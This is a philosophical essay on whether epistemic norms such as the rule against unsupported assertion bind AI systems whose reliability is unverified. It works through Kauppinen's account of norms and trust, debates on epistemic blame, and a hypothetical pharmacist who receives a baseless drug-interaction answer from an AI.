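# Whether epistemic norms bind AI systems whose reliability cannot yet be verified

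## What is the argument that only sources one could trust are bound by epistemic norms?

An epistemic norm is a rule about believing, inferring or asserting, such as the rule against stating as fact something one has no evidence for. Philosophers developed the idea with people in mind. AI systems now answer factual questions, and users often take those answers much as they would take a person's word, which raises the question of whether the same norms apply to the systems. One argument, based on a link between epistemic norms and trust, is that these norms do not bind, or do not yet bind, a system whose reliability nobody has established.

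In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist asks an AI system whether a patient can take two drugs together. The system says the combination is safe, but it cites no source, gives no reason, expresses no doubt, and has consulted nothing to support the answer. Nobody, including the company that built it and the hospital that uses it, knows how often it errs on such questions. The pharmacist, who later learns that the answer had no basis, has a complaint, and the argument bears on what kind of complaint it can be.

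The case is invented but close to current practice. ECRI, an independent patient safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Clinicians increasingly use general chatbots that nobody has validated for healthcare, and these sound confident even when their answers are unreliable, according to ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. Specialised products also make mistakes. OpenEvidence is a medical search tool whose maker claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found errors in the tool's dosing recommendations for a heart medication.

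### Norms, standards and lies

The argument starts from a distinction that Antti Kauppinen draws in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability* (2018) between norms and mere evaluative standards. An evaluative standard ranks things as better or worse. Graders rank apples by colour and weight, for example, but nobody holds a pale apple to account for being pale. A norm is a rule that others may fittingly hold someone to account for breaking, unless that person has an excuse or an exemption. Someone has an excuse when something impaired or bypassed the capacities they needed on that occasion, so that holding them to account would be unfair. Someone has an exemption when they lack those capacities altogether, as in Kauppinen's example of a one-year-old who hits her brother.

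Evaluative standards plainly apply to what the AI system told the pharmacist. The answer is true or false, well or badly supported, and a test can score it. Whether a norm applies as well is a further question, and the case shows how the two come apart. Suppose the drugs turn out to be perfectly safe together. The answer then does well by the standard of accuracy. Yet a human colleague who gave the same answer on the same non-existent basis would have broken a rule against unsupported assertion, and got lucky. (Philosophers disagree about what the rule for assertion is. Some demand knowledge, others reasonable belief, or as much warrant as the conversation calls for. Kauppinen takes no side, and the pharmacist's case does not depend on one, since an answer with nothing behind it falls short on all of these views.)

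An epistemic fault is also different from a lie. Suppose two colleagues tell the pharmacist that the drugs are safe together. One knows that the drugs interact and is lying to cover up a prescribing mistake. The other sincerely believes they are safe because of a half-remembered remark. On Kauppinen's account, the lie breaks a moral norm, even though that norm concerns what the speaker believes. The lie merits blame and resentment, but it doesn't show that the liar is a poor judge of drug interactions, and the pharmacist might still want to know what the liar really thinks. The second colleague is honest, but their opinion on drug interactions now deserves less weight.

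In a hospital, the careless colleague may also deserve moral blame, because a patient's safety depends on the answer. Kauppinen allows that one act can break norms of several kinds. The epistemic fault is whatever still counts against the colleague as a source once we set aside all doubts about honesty and good will. This makes the notion useful for AI, because we can ask whether a system has committed an epistemic fault without first deciding whether it can lie or have good will.

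### Trust, reliance and reliability

For Kauppinen, to trust a source epistemically is to be ready to believe something because the source believes or says it, to be willing to inquire together with the source, and to have confidence in it, which includes a tendency to feel let down when what it says proves false. Someone can have one of these attitudes without another. For example, one might believe whatever an extremely cautious colleague believes, but not want to work through a hard case with that colleague, who almost never reaches a view.

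Reliance requires less than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts Richard Holton's account, in which relying on something means planning around the supposition that it will happen, which one can do while having doubts. A pharmacist relies in this way on the thermometer in a vaccine fridge. The entry also describes Annette Baier's well-known point that a person we trusted can betray us or let us down, while an alarm clock that breaks can only disappoint us. Most philosophers accept some such difference but disagree about what explains it. Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on is also disputed.

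Reliability is a property of a source, not an attitude towards it. Engineers define it as the probability that an item performs a required function under given conditions for a stated time, a definition that *Trust & Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* takes from Alessandro Birolini. For a source of information, the natural counterpart is the share of its claims, of a given kind and in given conditions, that are true. The kind and conditions matter because a system might do very well on common painkillers and badly on the drug combinations of intensive care, and a single average would hide the difference. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adds that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the particular cases in which it is unreliable.

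Every system that answers questions about drug interactions has some degree of reliability on them, even if nobody knows what it is. That reliability is verified when someone has good enough evidence to state it for the conditions of actual use. A system can undergo a fair amount of testing and still lack verified reliability. In September 2025, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it for major or contraindicated interactions only. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026) compares the model's warnings with those of UpToDate, a rule-based interaction checker. The model missed 25 interactions that UpToDate classed as major. Of its 726 warnings, 349 concerned combinations for which UpToDate listed no interaction.

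These results are a good reason for caution, but they do not give the pharmacist an error rate, so the model's reliability on the pharmacist's question is still unverified. Ceylan and colleagues report a "sensitivity" of 69.8%, which comes from comparing severity labels, "major" against "contraindicated", in the 84 patients who had a serious interaction according to UpToDate. It is not the share of dangerous combinations that the model caught. They also point out that UpToDate is a comparator, not a final authority, and they could not confirm that the model behind OpenAI's interface stayed the same during their two weeks of queries.

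### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A standard is an epistemic norm for a source only if breaking it makes it fitting to trust that source less.
2. It is fitting to trust a source less only if the source is a possible object of trust, meaning something that it would make sense to trust, whether or not anyone now does.
3. So epistemic norms bind only possible objects of trust.
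4. An AI system of unverified reliability is not a possible object of trust.
5. So epistemic norms do not bind an AI system of unverified reliability.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have put forward the whole of it about AI, though different writers hold parts of it. Step 1 is that if a norm binds a source, then trusting the source less is a fitting response to a breach. Step 2 is that if trusting it less is fitting, then it could make sense to trust the source. Step 3 combines these: if a norm binds a source, then it could make sense to trust that source. Given step 4, that it could not make sense to trust the source, step 5 concludes that the norm does not bind it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject step 1, 2 or 4, or show that a key phrase changes its meaning between steps.

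Step 1 comes from Kauppinen's definition, on which a standard is an epistemic norm if and only if breaking it makes reduced epistemic trust appropriate, other things being equal and excuses and exemptions aside. The argument needs only the "only if" half. *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures* (Heil 2025), which offers a new account of such reductions in trust, also begins from the observation that people often reduce their epistemic trust in someone who turns out to hold irrational beliefs.

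Step 2 can look like a truism, since nobody can withdraw trust that could not exist. Kauppinen comes close to stating it as a premise, remarking that a person whom everyone already distrusts can still break an epistemic norm, because we would be entitled to reduce our trust if we "did (or could)" have any. Step 2 rests on the words in brackets, and much depends on how one reads "could".

Step 4 has two quite different defences, one of which appeals to what AI systems are. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, holds that trust has a specific function which is missing when people deal with AI. He therefore concludes that people who follow Netflix's recommendations or Google's directions without knowing how the systems work have not begun to trust them. If he is right, step 4 is true, but the words "of unverified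 reliability" add nothing to it, because even a drug-interaction system that had passed every test anyone could devise could no more be an object of trust than the pharmacist's.

The other defence appeals to what we do not know about a system's reliability. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that trust in an AI system is rational when the system meets certain conditions, including demonstrated reliability and transparency about its limitations, and that users are right to withhold deference when it does not. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) similarly calls for the competence of such systems to be "demonstrable". On this defence, whether epistemic norms bind a system depends on whether its reliability has been verified. Strangely, the pharmacist's system would then come under those norms on the day somebody completed a good enough test, even if the system itself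 had not changed. A developer could also keep a system exempt from the norms simply by not testing it.

This defence also has a gap. It shows that the pharmacist would be unwise to trust the system, but step 4 does not obviously follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is plausible, because the conditions for having it exist, from trust that is justified, for instance by good evidence. I may have no reason to trust a stranger on a train about pharmacology and still be able to trust them. If step 2 concerns what one could plausibly trust and step 4 concerns what one could justifiably trust, the inference from step 2 to step 4 fails.

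Other arguments for and against the conclusion do not depend on trust. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built by optimisation, including large language models, can follow rules of the form "do not output X" but cannot be governed by norms such as "do not assert without evidential warrant", because applying such norms takes judgement about endlessly varied cases. If so, epistemic norms would not bind the pharmacist's system, however well anyone had tested it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues, against the conclusion, that people who form beliefs and make decisions based on AI outputs have already granted those outputs epistemic standing, and that treating something as making claims that one can challenge and that it can retract means entering a practice with its own norms. These practices are real evidence, but they may show only that people treat AI systems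 as answerable, which people can do even when the systems are not.

One might also doubt that the system asserted anything. Many philosophers hold that a speaker can assert only if the norms of assertion apply to it, and *Chatting with Bots* (2024) examines this view for chatbots. If the system made no assertion, it broke no norm of assertion. The five steps do not settle whether it made one, and they would apply just as well to a norm of inference.

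### What turns on the answer

If an epistemic norm binds the system, the pharmacist can say that the system broke it. The fitting response is then the one Kauppinen describes for people, which is to give the system's output on drug interactions less weight, to be less ready to work through a case with it, and to show this loss of trust where doing so might help. If the argument is sound, the pharmacist can say only that a tool failed, as the fridge thermometer might. In a note on exemptions, Kauppinen suggests that the right attitude to a subject exempt from epistemic norms is to keep no credibility score for it, rather than a low one. The hospital could still log the system's errors, as it does for its thermometers.

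The two responses may look the same from the outside, since in either case a sensible pharmacist checks the next answer against an interaction database or stops using the system. They differ over whose fault the answer was. When a tool fails, any complaint about fault passes to the developer who released it without knowing its error rate, the hospital that bought it, or the pharmacist who acted on its output. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*, reports that in October 2026 Mark DasGupta of the Association warned that pharmacists risk becoming "liability sinks" while the regulation of AI is in its infancy. Legal liability depends on legal norms, and a finding that epistemic norms bind the system would not relieve anyone of it. But if epistemic norms do not bind the system, any epistemic fault in telling a pharmacist, on no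 basis, that two drugs are safe together must belong to a human being or to nobody.

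## Why would breaking an epistemic norm be answered by less trust?

One of the pharmacist's two colleagues lied and merits resentment, while the other was careless and merits less trust. Step 1 of the argument rests on this contrast, and Kauppinen bases his account of epistemic norms on contrasts of this kind.

Kauppinen's first example comes from a real book, *The Battle of Britain* (2010) by the historian James Holland. Holland repeats a story about a French colonel who, in May 1940, refused to warn a fighter pilot that a German bomber was approaching, because the pilot had permission only for aerobatics that day. Kauppinen is sure that no such regulation existed and thinks a military historian should have known that. He does not suspect Holland of dishonesty, but he thinks readers should now believe the rest of what Holland says a little less readily.

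### How to tell one kind of norm from another

Kauppinen asks what makes a norm epistemic rather than moral, legal or social. He doubts that subject matter, origin or justification can distinguish these kinds of norm. Theft breaks both a moral norm and a legal one, so different kinds of norm can share a subject matter. They can also share an origin, since the elders of a village could set both its laws and its social norms. Moral, legal and social norms against free-riding may all be justified by the common good, and philosophers disagree about what justifies moral norms. Kauppinen admits that these arguments are not conclusive, but they give a reason to look for another answer.

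How people treat violators depends on the kind of norm. They shun or ridicule someone who breaks a social norm, and the state fines or imprisons someone who breaks a legal one. Breaking a moral norm merits blame, which includes resentment, indignation and the wrongdoer's own guilt. Kauppinen looks for the epistemic counterpart by asking what response fits someone who has broken only an epistemic norm.

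Pure cases are rare, because careless belief usually costs somebody something. The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself into believing that a rickety ship is seaworthy, and that man deserves moral blame as well. So Kauppinen invents Speculative Sam, who is holding forth in the pub about Ukraine. Sam declares that Putin will attack with the full force of Russian arms before the winter is over. When his friends ask for evidence, he has only what everyone at the table already knows, plus a claim to know the Russian soul. He believes what he says, and nothing hangs on it. (Kauppinen published this in 2018. Had Sam said it in January 2022, he would have been right, and no better informed.)

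Sam handles evidence badly, and his friends can respond to that by trusting him less about world politics. Resentment would be out of place, because nothing is wrong with his will or his regard for others.

Kauppinen generalises from Sam's case to the definition behind step 1, which he labels EN: a standard is an epistemic norm if and only if breaking it without an excuse or exemption makes less epistemic trust appropriate, other things being equal. A longer version, EN*, covers all three parts of such trust (belief, joint inquiry and confidence) and adds that it is fitting for anyone in the right position to let the violator notice the reduced trust. A raised eyebrow may be enough, and people make most such adjustments without thinking about them.

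The phrase "other things being equal" covers cases such as a teacher who keeps trusting a poor reasoner to encourage them. Kauppinen regards encouragement as the wrong kind of reason for epistemic trust, and it does not cancel the fault. Under the definition, a group accepts an epistemic norm when enough of its members regard less trust as the appropriate response to a breach, and a norm is objectively correct when less trust really is appropriate, whatever anyone thinks. A source could therefore break an epistemic norm even if all its users went on trusting it.

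### Why losing credibility can work as a sanction

Holding someone to account normally involves a sanction. Kauppinen uses the term broadly, for any response that tends to make conformity more likely once the violator notices it. A sanction need not be a punishment, so even a low opinion of someone can be one if they can tell that others hold it.

Kauppinen draws on Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) to show that losing credibility hurts enough to serve this purpose. Fricker studied speakers whom hearers believe too little because of prejudice about their class, race or sex. These speakers are harmed as knowers, because others do not treat them as people to learn from. They may also suffer practical harm, as when a court ignores a defendant's true account. If an undeserved loss of credibility is a harm, a deserved loss can partly serve as a penalty. Kauppinen adds that it is also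 bad for someone when others stop feeling let down by their mistakes, because that is how people treat a child.

Kauppinen argues that self-protection doesn't always explain why people show that they have lost trust in someone. They sometimes show it to an influential member of their profession although keeping quiet would be safer, just as people express moral blame when doing so harms them. This is a reply to a sceptic who might say that Sam's friends are only protecting themselves from bad information.

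### Beliefs that nobody chose

Most philosophers think that we cannot believe things at will. William Alston used this to argue against the view that unjustified belief is blameworthy belief. If people are obligated to do only what they can do, it makes no sense to blame them for beliefs they could not help. The same objection seems to apply to any epistemic norm for belief.

Kauppinen answers that what counts as an excuse depends on the kind of accountability. Suppose a reliable friend assures you that your drinks contained very little alcohol. You feel sober and drive home, but you are over the limit, and the police stop you for driving erratically. It would be unfair to resent you, but you should still pay the fine, because a fine does not imply that you meant any harm. Similarly, someone raised in a bizarre, isolated community may have acquired terrible habits of belief through no fault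 of their own. It would be unfair to blame this person, but it is appropriate to trust them very little.

On this view, lack of control is a moral excuse because it shows that nothing was wrong with the agent's will. An epistemic excuse has to show that the source is trustworthy despite the violation. Kauppinen's example is a student who temporarily adopts a faulty pattern of inference because a famous logic professor taught it. The inference still breaks a norm, but it reveals nothing bad about how the student forms beliefs. Lack of control does not show that a source is trustworthy, since a person can be helplessly and permanently gullible.

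Showing distrust can still have a point when people cannot change their minds at will, because they can decide where to look for evidence, whom to consult and how long to think, and they can train themselves to be warier of gossip. Holland may be unable to help believing the old fighter pilots he reveres, but he might start checking the pilots' stories if enough people he respects visibly trusted him less. Kauppinen adds that even if belief turned out to be subject only to evaluative standards, epistemic norms could still govern assertion, inference and deliberation.

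### Norms about knowledge that are not epistemic

Timothy Williamson holds that one should assert only what one knows, and he supports this with a lottery case. After the draw, but before either of us has heard the result, I tell you flatly that your ticket did not win. This is true, but my only grounds are the enormous odds against your ticket. Williamson thinks you may resent this when you discover my grounds, because I was "cheating". But resentment and cheating belong to morality. Applying his test, Kauppinen argues that the knowledge rule is therefore *pseudo-epistemic*, as far as this case shows. Such a rule concerns what the speaker is in a position to know, but the response to a breach is non-epistemic. The rule against lying is the plainest example of a pseudo-epistemic rule.

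Kauppinen thinks opponents of the knowledge rule make the same mistake. Jennifer Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda has not seen the scans and knows the diagnosis only from a very competent colleague, who gave no details. Lackey holds that the patient could rightly resent this, and concludes that knowledge is not always enough for proper assertion. Kauppinen agrees that something is wrong, but suspects that the fault is moral, because Matilda led a frightened man to expect an explanation she could not give. Whether she also broke an epistemic norm depends on whether she deserves less trust as a source, which is far from clear, since she relied on an excellent colleague. By the same test, the pharmacist's anger at a baseless answer would not be evidence that anything had broken an epistemic norm.

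### Is trusting someone less a way of blaming them?

Kauppinen reserves blame for morality. The philosopher Cameron Boult once agreed, and recalls in *Epistemic Blame* (2024) that his first draft on the subject argued against the idea of epistemic blame. He now thinks that people do blame one another for bad thinking, and gives an example from the television series *The Office*. Dwight becomes convinced, on no evidence, that his coworkers are conspiring to have him laid off. Jim is exasperated and asks how Dwight could think this. Jim does more than judge that Dwight's thinking is bad, yet he does not think that Dwight has done anything morally wrong. This is puzzling because a response seems less suited to a merely epistemic failing as it comes to resemble ordinary blame.

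Boult's solution, in *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame* (2021), adapts T. M. Scanlon's account of moral blame. For Scanlon, a relationship consists largely of the intentions and expectations people have towards each other. If a friend promises to meet me at the airport but doesn't come, and has no good excuse, I judge that he has fallen short of what friendship requires. To blame him is to change my intentions and expectations accordingly, perhaps by no longer taking him at his word. Anger may accompany the change, but Scanlon does not require it.

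Boult argues that members of an epistemic community stand in a relationship. Each intends to trust the others' word unless there is good reason not to, and expects the others to be trustworthy and to extend the same trust in return. A dogmatist who ignores excellent evidence impairs this relationship, as does a man who refuses to believe a woman out of prejudice. To blame such people epistemically is to judge that they have impaired the relationship and to revise one's intentions and expectations to fit that judgement, typically by trusting them less. Boult accepts that this makes epistemic blame very common. On this account, a shopper who trusts a cashier less because they saw the cashier do something intellectually remiss is blaming the cashier.

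The account depends largely on expectations, and Boult takes their basis from Sanford Goldberg. An expectation can be predictive, as when I expect my train to be late, or normative, as when I expect a colleague to have checked a dose and am entitled to hold them to it. As Heil summarises the view Boult draws from Goldberg, we have a general expectation that others will be reliable informants and will defer to reliable informants when appropriate. Mutual trust divides the work of finding things out and protects the information that a community shares. Special relationships, such as that between doctor and patient, add further expectations.

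Philippe Chuard and Nicholas Southwood deny that we are entitled to any of this, claiming that how we run our epistemic lives is not other people's business. Boult's *Standing to Epistemically Blame* (2021) draws on Goldberg to answer them. According to Buckley's *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility* (2025), Goldberg also holds the more ambitious thesis that our practices of holding one another to account ground epistemic norms, rather than the reverse. Jessica Brown worries that the general expectations are merely predictive. If they are, someone who fails to meet them has shown only that our prediction was wrong.

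### People whom we trust less but do not blame

Daniel Greco describes an ageing mother who sends a great deal of money to an email fraudster posing as a Nigerian prince. Because she is senile, her child does not blame her for believing the story. But the next time she reports a promising investment, the child will be less inclined to trust her and more inclined to check.

Smartt's *Scepticism about Epistemic Blame* describes a group of people who believe many absurd things but have excuses. One is four years old, one grew up in a cult, one drank coffee that somebody had drugged, and one has a serious cognitive impairment. It seems right to trust each of them less but wrong to blame any of them. If so, trusting someone less because of an epistemic failing cannot amount to blaming them.

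Boult replies that we expect others to avoid epistemic failings unless they have a legitimate excuse. On this view, the excused mother has not impaired the relationship, and her child's caution is not blame. Adam Piovarchy objects in *Epistemic Blame isn’t Relationship Modification* that if people with an excuse never violate our expectations, they look just like people whose beliefs were justified all along. Boult would also need an independent account of excuses, and that account would settle who is blameworthy without reference to relationships.

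Boult can also appeal to what a failing reveals about a person's regard for others. This appeal works well in Scanlon's moral cases. A friend who misses my house move because he is in a coma has not shown that he cares too little about me. But most people who hold contradictory beliefs do not show disregard for anyone either. They think they are following the evidence and have not noticed the contradiction. Piovarchy concludes that, on this version, almost nobody would be epistemically blameworthy.

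Smartt also argues that epistemic blame is redundant. Sinan Dogramaci holds that when we call a belief irrational, we warn others not to defer to the believer and press the believer to do better. If ordinary evaluation already does both, Smartt sees nothing left for epistemic blame to do. This is a problem for Kauppinen, even though he doesn't believe in epistemic blame either. If trusting someone less is simply part of evaluating them, reduced trust cannot distinguish norms from evaluative standards, such as those for grading apples.

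People can judge a belief to be bad without trusting the believer less, so the threat is weaker than it looks. As Buckley points out, someone may recognise that a friend has violated an epistemic norm and still decide to give them a second chance. Piovarchy (2025), in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, notes that we can sincerely call a person irrational and go on relying on them. Piovarchy thinks that epistemic blame exists and serves to uphold norms that matter to a community. But he separates it from judgements of reliability, because we can coherently call someone too irrational to rely on and say that we don't blame them for it.

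Greco's case is a much weaker objection to Kauppinen than to Boult. On Kauppinen's account, the mother, like the person from the isolated community, is excused from blame but not from a loss of trust, because her senility gives no assurance that her judgement is sound. She would be exempt only if her condition were so severe that she lacked the relevant capacities altogether.

### Trust and driving licences

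Heil thinks both sides have misclassified the response. Legal systems have punishments, which presuppose fault, and what Heil calls non-punitive measures, which serve to prevent further harm. German criminal law provides for several such measures, including commitment to a psychiatric hospital and the loss of a driving licence. A court may fine a street racer as punishment and, to protect other road users, also take away their licence. It may take away the licence of an ill driver who is not to blame. Heil proposes that we reduce epistemic trust for a similar reason, to stop unreliable informants from spreading badly formed beliefs through the community.

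The comparison is quite detailed:

| | Losing a driving licence | Losing epistemic trust |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it? | Unlawful conduct, such as an illegal street race | An epistemic failing, such as choosing shares on a fortune-teller's advice |
| What does it cost? | The freedom to drive | Standing as a source, with the harms that Fricker describes |
| Must the person be at fault? | No: the cause may be an illness | No: the cause may be senility |
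| What must others expect? | Further unsafe driving | Further failings that are likely enough and, Heil suggests tentatively, serious enough |
| How long may it last? | While the underlying condition persists | While the underlying condition persists |
| Does it come with help? | Only indirectly, because drivers want their licences back | Sometimes, in the form of criticism, explanation or tutoring |

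Heil differs from Kauppinen mainly in requiring an expectation of further failings. In Heil's view, an isolated mistake by an ordinary person does not justify a loss of trust. The mistake has to come from something that will probably produce more mistakes, and trust should return when that cause goes away. Heil borrows an example from Boult about a man named Barney, who unknowingly drives through a region full of fake barns. It makes sense to trust Barney less about barns while he is there, and to trust him again once he has left.

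Defenders of Boult can reply that when people are not at fault, we rely on them less but do not trust them less, as Boult and Sebastian Schmidt have both suggested. Greco's case would then involve no loss of trust. Heil calls the suggestion a nonstarter because, on the orthodox view, trust is reliance plus some further ingredient, so anyone who becomes less willing to rely on a person also becomes less willing to trust them.

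Heil's reply seems right about the mother, whom her child presumably used to trust. But it does not show that the child has withdrawn everything that trust involves. Trust, on Kauppinen's account, has several parts, and the child might stop believing the mother's financial advice but still be happy to work through the family accounts with her. Heil also assumes that there was trust to begin with. Someone who has only ever relied on a fridge thermometer can rely on it less without any loss of trust.

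Kauppinen's evidence that reduced trust is more than self-protection does not count against Heil, because reducing trust can also protect other people. If I show an eminent colleague that I no longer believe their claims, I may suffer for it, but I may also keep others from believing those claims. A judge who takes away someone's driving licence likewise protects other people.

### A broken norm or a risky source?

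If a source can deserve less trust without being at fault, then perhaps the loss of trust shows only that the source is risky. Heil requires an epistemic failing, not just suspicion, but a failing can be any epistemic conduct that we evaluate negatively, including improper functioning. We can evaluate conduct negatively without supposing that anyone is accountable for it. For example, we should discount what Barney says about barns, even though his eyesight and habits are fine and it is hard to name a rule he has broken, unless it is a very demanding one that forbids any belief short of knowledge.

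Buckley argues that trusting a source less can be a way of holding it accountable, even when the source's thinking is faultless. In his main example, Diligent Doug lives in a community whose leaders have cut off outside evidence about climate change. Doug often researches the subject at the library, reasons flawlessly from what he finds, and concludes that human-induced climate change is not real. Buckley holds that outsiders should not take Doug's word on the subject, and that by refusing to, they hold him accountable without blaming him. Buckley reads Kauppinen as disagreeing, because Kauppinen ties epistemic accountability to bad habits of belief.

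Buckley contrasts this response with "mere differential reliance", the adjustment we make to a faulty clock or to a person talking in their sleep. Doug is awake, rational and able to tell people things, so Buckley thinks the comparison with a clock fails. These facts show that outsiders could hold Doug to account, but not that they are doing so when they discount his views on the climate. For that, Buckley also needs the claim that Doug's false belief violates a standard for which he is answerable, and someone who thinks Doug did everything right will not accept that claim. One can explain the caution just as well by saying that bad luck made Doug a bad source on this topic.

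So it seems we cannot infer that a source has broken a norm from the fact that it is fitting to trust it less. Step 1 does not depend on that inference, because it is the converse claim that if a norm binds a source, breaking it makes it fitting to trust the source less. Barney and Doug are not counterexamples to that claim. A counterexample would be a source that breaks an epistemic norm without excuse and still deserves as much trust as before.

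Heil's work contains a possible counterexample. Suppose you clumsily drop a pile of newspapers, pick up the wrong one and form a false belief about today's winning lottery numbers. Heil considers you blameworthy, although the slip reveals nothing about your character and gives nobody reason to expect more slips. If that is right, you broke a norm without an excuse, but on Heil's account it would be inappropriate to trust you less.

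Kauppinen could say that a source's general trustworthiness is itself the excuse, but then every trustworthy source would always have one. He has a better reply, since he remarks that even an excused violation would be grounds for less trust if we considered it in isolation. On this reading, a breach always counts against a source to some extent, but a good record can outweigh it. One gullibly repeated anecdote, for example, counts only slightly against a historian who has written a thousand careful pages.

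The reply saves step 1 but creates a difficulty for step 2, the claim that only a possible object of trust can fittingly lose trust. If trusting a source less only means expecting more errors from it, we can trust a thermometer less, and step 2 is false. For both steps to hold, trusting less has to mean what it means in Speculative Sam's case, where his friends hold him to account and he loses standing in their eyes.

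Heil offers a way to deny step 1 in this richer sense. The fitting response to a culpable epistemic failing might be criticism, such as telling someone that their belief is irrational. Reducing trust would then be a separate precaution for when we expect more such failings, and a norm could bind a source even if breaking it did not make it fitting to trust the source less. Kauppinen would have to show that criticism not backed by some loss of trust is either moral blame or mere grading. His argument from Sam makes that plausible, since it is hard to see what Sam's friends could do, other than reduce their trust, that would be neither blame nor grading. Heil only sketches the alternative, but nobody has yet ruled it out.

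## Must a source be trusted already, or only be possible to trust?

Step 2 of the argument is that something can fittingly lose trust only if one could trust it. Step 4 is that one could not trust an AI system whose reliability is unverified. The argument works only if "could" means the same thing in both steps.

### Three readings of "could trust"

To say that someone could trust a source may mean that the source is the sort of thing it makes sense to trust. It may mean that someone would be justified in trusting it, usually because they have good evidence. Or it may mean only that someone does trust it. A gambler may trust a tipster without any justification. And anyone who looked up the record of an excellent doctor new to a town would be justified in trusting her, even if nobody there does yet.

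Trust that makes sense resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls plausible trust. In the entry's example, two people who feel only antagonism towards each other cannot have such trust. But two pharmacists who detest each other can still break a rule against unsupported assertion, even if neither could bring themselves to trust the other. Step 2 therefore has to concern the source alone, and whether trusting it would make sense if the people around it were willing to.

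Kauppinen allows for this with the phrase "other things being equal", which also covers the long dead and people whom everyone already distrusts. The test is whether the violation would be a reason to trust the source less if we did trust it. When we imagine trusting it, we should imagine a change only in ourselves and keep the source as it was when it made its claim, because otherwise everything would pass. We could trust the fridge thermometer if it had a mind, but that does not bring the actual thermometer under any norm.

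### Five sources

The three readings give different results for different sources:

| Source | Would trusting it make sense? | Would someone be justified in trusting it? | Does anyone trust it? | Can it break an epistemic norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forgotten historian, long dead, who repeated gossip as fact | Yes | Not without checking | No | Yes, he did so when he wrote |
| A crank whom nobody believes any more | Yes | No | No | Yes |
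| A stranger on a train who recommends a medicine | Yes | Disputed | Not yet | Yes |
| An infant | No | No | No | No |
| A new blood analyser that nobody has tested | No, on the usual view | No | No | No |

Only the answers about whether trust makes sense match the answers about norms in every row.

Heil might object to the first row. Heil treats reducing trust as a measure against living sources. When we seem to trust a dead author less, we are responding to living people who keep spreading the author's errors. But this objection concerns what anyone can do now about the historian's fault. He was at fault when he wrote, and his first readers could have trusted him less.

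The crank is puzzling because each new baseless claim seems to call for a response, although his listeners have no trust left to withdraw. *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame* describes a similar case, in which a man's husband forgets their anniversary flowers for the seventh year in a row. The man may be unable to lower his expectations further, but he can reaffirm that they are low. Heil suggests that further failings may make people slower to restore their trust, but also thinks that some trust should always remain. If a patient who has lost contact with reality says that the staff are abusing him, somebody should look into it.

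If epistemic norms bound only sources that someone would be justified in trusting, a source could escape them by breaking them often enough, as the crank would have. The same would follow if the norms bound only sources in which trust would be well-grounded, the Encyclopedia's term for trust placed in someone who really is trustworthy.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing a stranger. One side holds that a person's word is itself a reason for belief. The other holds that we need further evidence but often have it, for example from people's track records. Boult thinks both sides can accept his default of trusting other people's word. Their disagreement matters for a new AI system, because we may be able to infer little about it from our experience of people. But both sides still assume that trusting a stranger makes sense. The Encyclopedia also points out that we would have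 no need to trust people if we had a guarantee that they would come through for us. It would be odd if trust made sense only once somebody had verified a source's reliability, since people need trust most when they cannot check.

Suppose laboratory staff test the blood analyser and establish its error rate. They now have good reason to rely on it, but epistemic norms still do not bind it. Those norms bound the stranger before anyone had verified that the stranger was reliable. Verified reliability therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a norm to bind a source.

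### Where the argument changes its meaning

If "could trust" means "does trust", step 2 is false, because the stranger can break an epistemic norm before anyone trusts them. Step 4 is also doubtful, because many people seem to trust AI systems that nobody has properly tested, although they may only rely on these systems without trusting them.

Suppose instead that "could trust" means "would be justified in trusting". Step 4 now looks much better, because the pharmacist would be unwise to take the system's word, though one might be justified in giving a source a little weight long before one could state its reliability. But step 2 is false on this reading. If the crank still has a few followers, they should all trust him less because none of them is justified in trusting him. Step 2 would imply that they cannot fittingly trust him less.

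Step 2 is plausible if "could trust" means that trusting the source would make sense. Step 4 must then mean that trusting the pharmacist's system makes no sense, which doesn't follow from our not knowing its error rate. So there is no single reading of "could trust" on which step 2 is plausible and our ignorance supports step 4.

A defender might try to close this gap by appealing to psychology. The Encyclopedia notes that people may not be able to will themselves to trust someone without any evidence that the person is trustworthy. If nobody has evidence about the system, perhaps nobody can trust it. But people can take fluent and often correct answers as evidence of trustworthiness, whether or not they should. And if a wary pharmacist really could not trust the system, that would be a fact about the pharmacist, like the antagonism between the two colleagues.

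### A score of zero and no score

Kauppinen suggests that we keep no credibility score for exempt subjects, drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson wrote that we regard people exempt from moral responsibility as people to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". The epistemic counterpart of this attitude is to stay out of "the trust game altogether".

A school exam illustrates how this differs from a score of zero. A pupil who gets zero has taken the exam, and can appeal against the mark or do better next time. Somebody who never enrolled has no mark at all. The crank is like the pupil with zero, since his listeners have judged how he handles evidence and he could in principle win back their trust. The infant is like the person who never enrolled, because nobody thinks less of her as a source if she babbles when asked whether the door is locked.

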